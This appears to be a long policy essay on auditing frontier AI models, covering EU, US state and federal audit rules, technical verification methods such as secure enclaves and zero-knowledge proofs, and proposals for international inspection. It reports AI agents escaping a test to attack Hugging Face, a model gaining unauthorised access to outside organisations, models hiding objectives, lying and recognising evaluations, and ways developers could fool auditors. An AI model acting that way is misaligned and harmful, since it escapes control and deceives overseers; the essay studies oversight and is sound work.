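When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as contracts over at least the previous 12 months with the developer under evaluation or any other developer. The contract criterion would affect many of the people who know the work best. METR, for instance, has run pilot assessments with five developers. The regulation does not make such contracts disqualifying, so much will depend on how strictly officials interpret it.

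If the Commission appoints a virologist who advised a competitor eight months ago, the developer may send "reasoned observations" arguing that she fails the Act's criteria, which are expertise, independence from AI developers, and the ability to work carefully and objectively. The developer cannot veto the appointment, but the Commission may end it if the developer's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that she fails the criteria. The regulation does not require the evaluation to wait for that decision.

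A government can reject an IAEA inspector without giving a reason, whereas a developer in Europe has to prove that an expert is unfit. The European rule makes it much harder to remove an expert for asking good questions, but it is worse for a developer with a well-founded suspicion that it cannot prove, for example that an expert passes information to a foreign intelligence service. The criteria do not clearly cover such a case. The Commission can also dismiss an expert for inadequate security measures, but that may not help against a spy whose measures are excellent.

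### Secrecy and the right to a hearing

Article 78 of the Act obliges the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The regulation extends these duties to appointed experts and binds them to Article 339 of the EU's founding treaty, under which the duty of professional secrecy continues after the work ends. The Commission must assess experts' security arrangements before appointing them.

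The regulation has no cooling-off period, so an expert who has examined one developer's weights could join a competitor the following week. If the Commission proposes to fine a developer, the developer's outside lawyers, economists and technical advisers may read the confidential file, which can include documents from other companies. These advisers see much less than the experts do, but they must tell the Commission if they go to work for the developer or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation. There seems to be no good reason to exempt the experts from that duty.

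Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The developer can see every document that the findings mention, with other people's secrets removed. It can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU courts.

Developers and officials may also disagree about what counts as a secret. The Commission can require a company to justify each claim of secrecy, document by document, and to supply a version that others may read. If officials still want to disclose a passage, the company has a week to object. The Commission may then overrule the objection with a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosing anything. By contrast, Anthropic made the final decision on what METR left out.

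Neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation. The Commission could read a developer's most sensitive records, find no grounds for a fine, and publish nothing about the evaluation.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The Commission will evaluate few models itself, and most outside testing in Europe will probably follow the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company that hasn't signed. The Commission has told companies that don't sign to expect more requests for information.

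The Code, as published in July 2025, commits signatories to having qualified, independent external evaluators test models that may pose systemic risks. The developer chooses the evaluators, who need expertise in the risk at issue, experience of testing models and suitable security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. The developer may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their tests without the evaluators' permission.

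A company may go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the company searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it could reward a company for offering terms no good evaluator would accept.

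The Code provides for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means for a particular model. It says only that appropriate practice may be "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to their three access levels. They propose that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, with grey-box access for a big jump in capability and white-box access for a model whose release depends on the evaluation's result. A developer could interpret the same phrases as requiring less access.

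### The first requests

Lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026 but did not change these powers. The amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. In one, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.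 Both companies had volunteered documents, which the Office had found insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, "external evaluation" and the monitoring of how models are used.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test. If the exemption covers them, the AI Office would have the least power over models that developers use only internally, which may be the most capable ones.

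There is no public sign that the Office has demanded access to a model or appointed an expert. The European Commission calls informal talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for when talks fall short. The Office may also lack the staff to use those powers. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

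### Three states with one template

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are both law, and neither requires an audit. They require large developers to report serious incidents and to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A developer must describe how it uses outside evaluators, but it could comply while making little use of them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes laws of this kind as relying on documents that developers write about themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the Californian approach as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing fast, but concludes that the state needs a stronger system of outside assessment.

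Illinois used the same template and added an audit requirement. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires them for frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

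The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with frontier safety specialists but doesn't need official approval. The law doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether free tokens like those METR receives would count. The law also doesn't bar auditors who hope to be rehired the following year.

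The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer may insist that the auditor read documents on the premises, and may forbid notes or copies. The IAEA's model agreement also allows reading on the premises for sensitive drawings. A ban on notes is harsher, because an auditor reconstructing a 200-page test report from memory will make mistakes, and the developer can then dispute the findings.

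Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can ask for the report, but the law entitles them only to a copy with the same redactions. This is a serious weakness, because officials will find it hard to tell whether a redaction was justified without seeing what was removed.

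The audit is also narrow, because the auditor checks only whether the company has done what the law requires, mainly whether it has followed its own framework. A company whose framework sets a careless threshold for a model's dangerous knowledge of viruses still passes if it keeps to that threshold.

Two other states, California and Virginia, are working on the supply of auditors. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on some of these measures, describes two new California laws. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and AB 1405 requires anyone offering AI audits to join a state register. Virginia's HB 797 requires a study of how to license auditors. Unlike Illinois, California does not require frontier developers to hire auditors, but nobody regulates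 the auditors hired under the Illinois requirement.

### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill, H.R. 9925, would require audits and license some of the auditors. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

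The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework. The rules closely resemble those in Illinois, but the auditor could also question staff and examine systems, and an official in the Commerce Department would receive an unredacted copy of what the developer publishes.

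A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework is good enough, including for models that the company uses only internally. The organization would report at least every six months to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer would have no chance to soften the version that officials read.

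A new under secretary of commerce would license these bodies after checking that they are independent of the AI industry. The developer could impose only "narrowly tailored" secrecy rules on them, and the audit report would have to describe any important limit on access. The public would get a redacted copy within 30 days. If federal or state law officers thought a redaction too broad, they could ask the under secretary to read the original and rule on the redaction within another 30 days. This is the only American measure that would let an outsider read the redacted text and decide whether it should stay hidden.

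| Measure | Status | Who chooses the auditor | Independence | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Law; powers since August 2026 | The Commission | Ownership, staff, and contracts with any developer in at least the past 12 months | Up to an employee's level, including weights | No duty to publish; the Commission decides disputes over secrets |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | Law | No audit required | None set | None set | Developers publish their own reports, with redactions |
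| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | The developer, which also pays | No financial interest; fee may not depend on the result | Reasonably necessary materials | Redacted report within 30 days |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Bill | The developer, which may pay | As in Illinois | Adds staff and systems | As in Illinois, but an official gets the unredacted text |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Bill | The developer, from licensed bodies | A licence requires independence from the AI industry | Unredacted materials, staff and systems on request | Redacted report within 30 days; an official can review redactions |

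Under the bill, these licensed bodies lose their licence if a model they approved turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless they had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. A cautious body would therefore recommend many fixes to protect itself. Victims of a disaster could sue the body only for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection from lawsuits, few firms would audit a product that might cause billions of dollars of damage. But the bill protects a merely careless auditor as fully as a diligent one, so the only penalty a careless auditor risks is losing its licence.

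These bodies would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which is how the bill defines an acceptable level of safety. No agreed method for doing this exists. In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a federal plan from OpenAI because its audits relied on methods "that do not yet exist". The FRONTIER Act has the same problem, and would leave licence applicants to propose their own methods and the under secretary to decide whether those are adequate.

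If Congress passed the bill, the audits in Illinois might never begin. The bill would stop states from imposing new audit duties on developers for catastrophic risks, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the kind it targets. Companies would follow one national rule instead of three overlapping state ones. That rule would be stricter than the Illinois law for very large developers but would add little for the rest.

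### Public or private auditors

The European rules let a public body run the evaluation, while the American measures leave it to private firms. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine existing regimes, most of them American, to try to work out which arrangement suits which audit. The regimes include the certification of airliners, the approval of radio devices and medical software, and the audit of company accounts.

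Public bodies tended to do more of the audit work themselves in industries that scored high on uncertainty of risks, potential harm to outsiders, the cost of checking a company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information. In aviation, they help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private firms collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only supervises the firms. Public bodies also did more in industries with few companies.

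Frontier AI scores high on all of these counts. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies participate directly in the most sensitive evaluations, those that examine the model's internals. Private firms under public supervision could handle black-box tests and audits of governance and security, where other industries already have experienced auditors. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the United States might need hundreds of staff.

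The study shows how governments have divided the work, but it did not measure which divisions work best, as its method section states. Governments may have taken over aviation audits because crashes make headlines, whether or not government inspectors are better. The recommendation also assumes that an audit works when the auditor's strengths match the industry's risks, which is plausible but cannot be proved from nine cases.

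Sensitive information, which Stein and colleagues treat as a reason to prefer public auditors, has become a weaker reason since 2024. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave private nonprofits access to some of their most closely guarded records. A public body's stronger advantage is that it can compel access. The AI Office can fine a developer that withholds access, whereas Apollo could only complain when OpenAI offered less than it wanted.

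Private auditors have the advantage in skill and speed. Developers release new models every few months, and a government that tested each one itself would need to hire specialists at salaries it rarely pays. Public bodies aren't necessarily impartial either. Stein and colleagues count them among the most independent auditors, but former officials say the White House has asked the staff of the American testing centre to report to it informally. A government that wants its companies to outcompete China's also has a reason to audit them leniently.

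Much of the trouble with private auditors comes from letting the audited company hire them, which can be changed. Stein and colleagues cite an experiment that Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, on firms that audited factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, but the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The effect might be smaller in AI, because measuring smoke particles is easier than judging a model. Still, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act let the audited company hire its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment.

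The European rules come closer to the better arrangement, since the Commission can appoint a private expert whom the developer has neither chosen nor paid. Congress could achieve most of this by having the under secretary assign a licensed body to each developer. But the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, so an administration that wanted lenient audits could then pick the auditors as well as license them. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, would prevent it from picking them, if there were enough licensed bodies to draw from.

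## Technical ways to limit what an audit reveals

European officials may demand a model's weights only if the evaluation requires them, and auditors in Illinois may see what is "reasonably necessary". Both rules work only if someone can determine how much access an audit needs. Researchers have begun to measure this, and engineers have built ways to answer an auditor's questions without handing over the underlying material.

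### How much an auditor needs to see

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only question a model miss too much. With deeper access, they can also run stronger attacks on the model and study how it reaches its answers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an auditing game that supports this, in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective and a team that could only send it questions did not.

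Goyal, Cen and Ho tested how much each extra degree of access helps an auditor, and whether more data or computing power can make up for missing access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to perform three auditing tasks. For each task, they varied the depth of the probe's access to the model, the number of queries it could use and its size, and ran every combination 64 times. In the two detection tasks, a score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect.

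| Task | Models audited | Effect of deeper access | Effect of more queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | Cut the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, given a fairly large probe |
| Detect whether the developer passed off the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Raised the score from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helped up to about 100 queries per model |
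| Detect lies | Four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The first internal layer added 0.13, and each further layer 0.01 or less | Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added 0.17 without internal access and 0.06 with it |

The first result is unsurprising, because unequal treatment shows up in a model's outputs and the auditor mainly needs enough of them. In lie detection, more data could make up for most of the missing access. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals scored 0.90, while one with 100 transcripts and a single internal layer scored 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and that one layer, the score was 0.98.

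This is encouraging for developers, who can share the signals from one layer without sharing the weights. But the probes had learned from models that were told to lie. On kinds of lies absent from their training, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data, and on one kind some probes did no better than chance. Goyal and colleagues did not test access to weights or training data, so their results don't show what access the auditor in the virus example needs. The results don't yet justify a rule that one layer is enough, but they do support matching access to the question an audit is trying to answer.

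### Working on the developer's machines

The simplest protection is to have auditors work on the developer's premises. The developer screens them, gives them accounts that expire, limits their access to the files their task requires and records what they do. Charnock and colleagues list these measures along with escorts and on-site reading rooms, all of which other industries already use. METR's staff worked on Anthropic's hardware in 2026 under a similar arrangement.

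An auditor working on the developer's premises can follow up on a surprising record by looking at related ones, which is hard to do with the more automated methods. The weights stay on the premises unless someone defeats the developer's security, but the auditor may remember proprietary details after she leaves. The developer also has to spare employees to prepare the material and answer her questions. She has to trust that the files she is shown are complete and that she is testing the right model.

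Working on site does not guarantee auditors useful access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the inquiry covered only seven questions agreed in advance, and that the researchers could not query the main model involved. Secrecy alone is a weak reason for that restriction, since the researchers could have queried the model on OpenAI's machines without taking a copy, but OpenAI may have had other reasons to keep people away from a model that had just attacked another company.

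### Testing the internals through an interface

An auditor can also run some white-box tests remotely. For example, to test whether brief retraining brings back a model's hidden virology knowledge, she could send the developer's server a set of virology texts. The server trains a temporary copy of the model on them, lets her question the copy and then deletes it, so she never holds the weights. She could use the same kind of interface to request the signals from one layer, or to alter them and see how the answer changes.

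The log-probabilities and other numbers returned to an auditor can still leak design details. A developer could reduce the leak by rounding the numbers, capping the number of requests, or running the auditor's lie detector on its own server and returning only the score. Building an interface with these limits takes engineering time, but the developer can then offer it to several auditors.

The auditor's main problem is that the developer runs the server, so it can read her test questions and could answer them from a different model. The second task in the table is a simple version of that fraud. Probes given only the model's final yes or no could not detect the switch, however many queries they had. Probes given internal signals did better, because a false answer is easier to invent than matching activity across several layers. A determined developer might fake that activity too, and Goyal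 and colleagues expect that an auditor would need a capable probe and many samples to notice.

### Hiding the test and the model from each other

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted, so even the computer's owner should be unable to read them. Outsiders can also check which program is running inside. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains this check, called attestation. The hardware signs a certificate identifying the code it has loaded. An outsider compares the certificate with a published fingerprint, a short string computed from the code, which changes if anyone alters the code. If the two match, she can send her encrypted material to the enclave.

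Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute tried the idea in 2024, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined is a nonprofit, and PySyft is its software for computing on data the parties don't share. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and part of a public set of biology questions, so neither side had secrets at risk. It did expose missing security features.

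In August 2026, Google DeepMind let outside evaluators test a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on confidential prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the tests. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that builds benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, which tried to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses. Before these tests, Google had kept outsiders' prompts confidential through contracts and a promise not to log them.

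The tests ran in an enclave on NVIDIA H100 chips in Google's cloud. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the technical report on the pilots, notes that an enclave does not hide two parties' secrets from each other by default. PySyft provided a procedure for doing so, in which each side submitted its code and files and the parties approved them before anything ran. The pilots were more a test of the method than of a frontier model, because Flash-Lite is small and Google already had much stronger models.

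Enclaves need little extra computing power. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements on an H100 in which this protection reduced the chip's output by 2.9 per cent when it handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4 per cent when it handled one. The organisational burden is greater. Charnock and colleagues noted in January that all the parties still had to be online at the same time.

The parties no longer have to trust each other, but they must trust the chip maker's hardware and secret keys. According to *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze, NVIDIA does not promise that the H100 enclave will withstand sophisticated physical attacks. This matters because the enclave in the pilots was in a cloud run by Google, the company under test. Nothing suggests that Google tampered with it, but a government testing a rival's model would probably want a machine that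 neither side could open alone.

Secrets can also leak from the systems around an enclave. Miller describes how the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to providers, then disconnected three providers, apparently including one that runs only enclave-based services. This is a reason to check the whole path that a prompt takes, though it doesn't show that anyone broke the enclave itself.

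### Proving which model answered

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require anyone to trust the chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the weights that reveals nothing about them and ties the developer to that exact version. For each answer, the developer's computers translate the model's calculation into a very long list of equations and produce a proof that the committed weights and the prompt lead to that answer. Anyone can check the proof with little computation, and producing a valid one for a false claim is practically impossible. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only the relation written into the equations, so anything they omit remains unproved.

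Random numbers mixed into the proof keep the weights hidden. *Sable* (2026) describes a system without this masking, meant for models whose weights are public. On a closed model, unmasked proofs of this kind would reveal the weights after about 20,000 uses, which an auditor would reach by running a 1,000-question test 20 times.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype, on 2 November. Anthropic built it with academic researchers so that users could check whether a reply came from the promised model, and suggested such proofs could also help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that FlashProve proved the output of Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, at 110 tokens per second on one H100. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic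 open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the ordinary computation.

No company would accept that overhead on every customer's question, but an audit involves far fewer questions. If a test has 1,000 questions, and each question and its answer total 500 tokens, one chip proving 110 tokens per second could prove all 500,000 tokens in about 76 minutes. Tests of AI agents can take far longer. A thousand tasks of a million tokens each would take the same chip about 105 days, or a hundred chips about one day, even if long texts took no more time per token than short ones.

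Song, who has built a competing system, identifies a more basic weakness. FlashProve's proofs cover a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, while companies run their models with rounded decimals. The two versions can produce different outputs on long texts, or when two possible next words are almost equally likely. An honest developer might then be unable to prove an answer that its model really gave.

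FlashProve-Next works with the rounded decimals and saves effort by checking random pieces of the calculation. If a share *s* of the pieces is wrong and the proof covers *k* of them, the developer escapes detection with probability (1 − *s*)^*k*. With half the pieces wrong and 105 checks, this probability is about 1 in 4 × 10^31. Even a developer that made 2^64 attempts would have less than one chance in a trillion of getting a false proof accepted.

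However, at this setting a developer that did slightly less than half of the work wrongly could pass every time. If the limit were lowered to a tenth, each proof would take about 6.6 times as much computation. In one of Song's tests, a proof for a small model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 570 seconds, compared with 5.5 seconds for the reply itself. Song therefore suggests proving about 1 per cent of replies, after the developer has committed to all of them.

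### Checking a secret score, step by step

Suppose a developer reports that its unreleased model refuses 97 per cent of dangerous virology requests. A government institute wants to check that figure with 1,000 secret prompts. The developer won't release the weights, and the institute won't release the prompts, because the developer could train the model to refuse exactly those. They could use an enclave to run the test as follows.

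1. The developer computes a fingerprint of everything that shapes the answers, including the weights, the standing instructions and the safety filters. The institute computes one of its prompts and its marking rules. They exchange fingerprints, so neither can swap its files later without the other noticing.
2. Both sides read the program that will run the test. The developer makes sure that it cannot copy the weights out, and the institute makes sure that it keeps no record of the prompts.
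3. The enclave loads the program and the hardware signs its certificate. Each side checks the certificate before sending its encrypted files and the key to them.
4. The program recomputes both fingerprints and stops if either is wrong. Otherwise it puts the 1,000 prompts to the model and marks the replies.
5. The enclave releases the number of refusals, with a signature that ties it to the program and both sets of files, and erases everything else.

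If the model refused 912 of the 1,000 prompts, its score would be 91.2 per cent, with a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points either way. Chance does not explain the gap between that score and 97 per cent. The institute can publish the score, the fingerprints and the certificate, and readers can check that they belong together without seeing the prompts.

The score reveals almost nothing about the model. A number between 0 and 1,000 carries about 10 bits of information, while the weights of a large model take up more than a trillion bits. Repeated runs are riskier because the institute could submit its prompts one at a time and learn how the model handled each, and the developer could keep adjusting the model until it passed. The two sides therefore need to agree on a maximum number of runs.

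The developer and the institute also need a plan for disputes. The developer may say that the institute's program marked some careful, harmless answers as failures, and nobody can look at the 88 cases to check. They could open ten of the cases at random, but the institute could not reuse those prompts afterward.

A zero-knowledge proof would be only a partial substitute here. It would hide the weights from the institute, but the developer would have to see the prompts to run the model and build the proof. Revealing the prompts may be acceptable for a test that the institute is willing to use only once, provided the developer commits to its weights before seeing them.

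### What a correct computation leaves out

Even if every step in that example worked, the score could still mislead, because the developer might submit a more cautious model than the one it later sells. Proofs like FlashProve's could help the institute detect this. It could question the public product and demand proof that the replies came from the weights it had tested. The institute couldn't do this for a model that the developer uses only internally, because there would be no public product to question.

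A fingerprint also doesn't show whether the files behind it make up a serious model. Song describes the "Hollow-LLM" attack, in which someone fills a nominally huge model with weights that are mostly zeros or simple patterns. The proofs remain valid even though the model does hardly any real work. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) note that existing proofs cover a single run of the model, not the tools an agent uses. If an agent searches a database during a test, a dishonest provider could invent the search results and still prove that the model responded to them correctly.

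Even when auditors test the right model, it may behave differently than it does in normal use. Goyal and colleagues cite evidence that language models often recognise when they are being evaluated. Keeping the prompts secret stops the developer from training on them, but the model could still recognise a test from being asked 1,000 virology questions in a row.

Claims about a model's training are harder to prove than claims about its answers. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a proof of how well a finished model meets a training objective. The proof needs only one pass through the model, so the computation required doesn't grow with the length of training, but it also doesn't retrace the training process. In the virus example, the auditor wants to know what the data filter missed. A developer could commit to a dataset from which someone had already deleted the embarrassing files, and the proof would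 not reveal the deletion.

Company records raise the same difficulty. A program in an enclave could process Anthropic's secret figures on computing power and release only a yes or no on whether they explained its faster progress, much like the go/no-go check on enriched uranium. But the program would have to rely on the figures the company entered, whereas an inspector at a centrifuge plant holds the detector herself.

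Auditors can't conduct interviews through an enclave, because both sides must approve its program before it runs, and an investigator often finds the best question halfway through a conversation. If a developer's safety filter was weaker than promised, an enclave could measure the gap. But the auditor would have to read the engineers' messages and talk to them to learn whether they had made a mistake or had weakened the filter to meet a release date.

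## Who could inspect models under an international agreement

Only a human inspector can ask an engineer what she meant by a message, and under an international agreement that inspector might come from a rival country. There is no public sign that the US or Chinese government would admit such an inspector. Researchers and company heads have proposed several ways to run these inspections, but most have thought much more about what inspectors would look at than about who the inspectors would be.

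### What the two governments have said

The current American and Chinese talks on AI safety came out of a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that concerns about access and verification could hinder the talks. In September 2026, ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* said each country saw the other as the problem.

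On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng. The two sides agreed to keep talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Bessent said Washington wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

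An alert system doesn't require either government to let inspectors in. Each government decides what counts as an incident and what to tell the other. The White House science adviser's objection to a global governance structure doesn't quite rule out mutual inspection, because two countries could inspect each other without creating such a structure.

Some Chinese scholars want outside checks that reveal very little about the model. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University, who does not speak for the government, argues for repeatable third-party tests. Dong adds in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, treat proofs as one of three complementary approaches, alongside oversight and verification built into infrastructure.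 The choice of inspector matters most for oversight.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until someone knows how to develop it safely. Its researchers drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty's Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy by consensus and appoint the head of a technical body that does the daily work. Either country could veto that body's decisions.

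The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and requires permission for runs that use between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the upper limit. Sixteen of NVIDIA's H100 chips would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

To get permission for a training run, a country would have to show the technical body all the training code and data. The body's staff would read them under supervision, with a log of what they opened. Inspectors representing the United States and China would also have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either could withhold approval. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and they could not take away data or storage devices. The draft has no rule on whether the host may turn away a particular inspector at this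 stage.

Challenge inspections follow credible information about a violation. Both the inspected country and the country that asked for the inspection must approve the team, and the technical body keeps lists of approved people. The host must open the site within 24 hours, but no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The Council must first agree to each inspection by consensus, so either the United States or China, the two countries with the most advanced models, could block an inspection of itself. For them, that power matters more than a veto over individual inspectors.

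The two countries would also supply auditors to work inside high-risk organisations and would interview researchers, whose own governments could sit in. Military and other sensitive sites could give foreign inspectors less physical access and rely more on automated checks. No part of the draft gives developers a veto.

The secrecy rules conflict. Inspectors on a challenge inspection must take "absolute care" of sensitive information and pass on only what bears on the agreement. But another clause requires the technical body to give the American and Chinese governments everything it receives, unfiltered, for verification efforts that build on their intelligence services. A separate article probably protects model weights, because it stops countries from gaining access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Training code and data have no such exception, so a developer in either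 country that submitted its code would have to assume that the other country's intelligence services would read it.

Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that neither power would rely on an intermediary's analysis, which is probably true. They also concede that verification risks leaking sensitive information. A stolen method would be less useful while the treaty banned large training runs, but it would regain its value as soon as a country left. UNSCOM lost control of what it learned in Iraq after sharing it with governments, and MIRI's draft would require that kind of sharing.

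The draft sets no penalty for an inspector who leaks, no cooling-off period and no duty that expressly continues after the job ends. It leaves many details to unwritten annexes. The head of the technical body could publish detailed information if doing so might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

### Inspectors inside the laboratories

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, an arrangement it calls Whole-Lab Inspection. Inspectors could read code, work logs, staff messages and records of computing use, but could not change anything. They could also question employees, examine the hardware, and direct the company's own AI agents, or trusted outside ones, to search the records for violations.

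Inspectors with that much access would be hard to fool, but they could also read most of what a competitor wants to know. Choussat and Khoja argue that a determined state can steal those secrets anyway, through bribed insiders, cyberattacks or staff who change jobs. They are probably right that many methods leak, but a spy who gets fragments over several months, without knowing which of them worked, has much less than an inspector who can search the whole archive in an afternoon. Choussat and Khoja do not discuss who would choose the inspectors, whether a government or company could refuse one, or what duty of secrecy they would have.

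*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) separates two jobs that Whole-Lab Inspection combines. In its terms, inspectors confirm that buildings and hardware match a country's declarations, while assessors judge compliance from the information they are given, which might include code, data or models inside a tightly controlled facility. An inspector looking at racks and cables in a data centre is very unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive, but an assessor who reads training code almost certainly will.

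A country that turns away a hardware inspector does little damage, because someone else can count the same racks, but turning away an assessor who understands the code could end the inquiry.

Harack and colleagues prefer to rely on hardware and cryptography where possible, and think that a few years of intense work could make rules about data-centre computing verifiable. They trust interviews less, because a government with something to hide can ensure that inspectors meet only loyal staff. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. If so, the choice of inspectors would matter most in an agreement's early years.

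### Rivals and national institutes as testers

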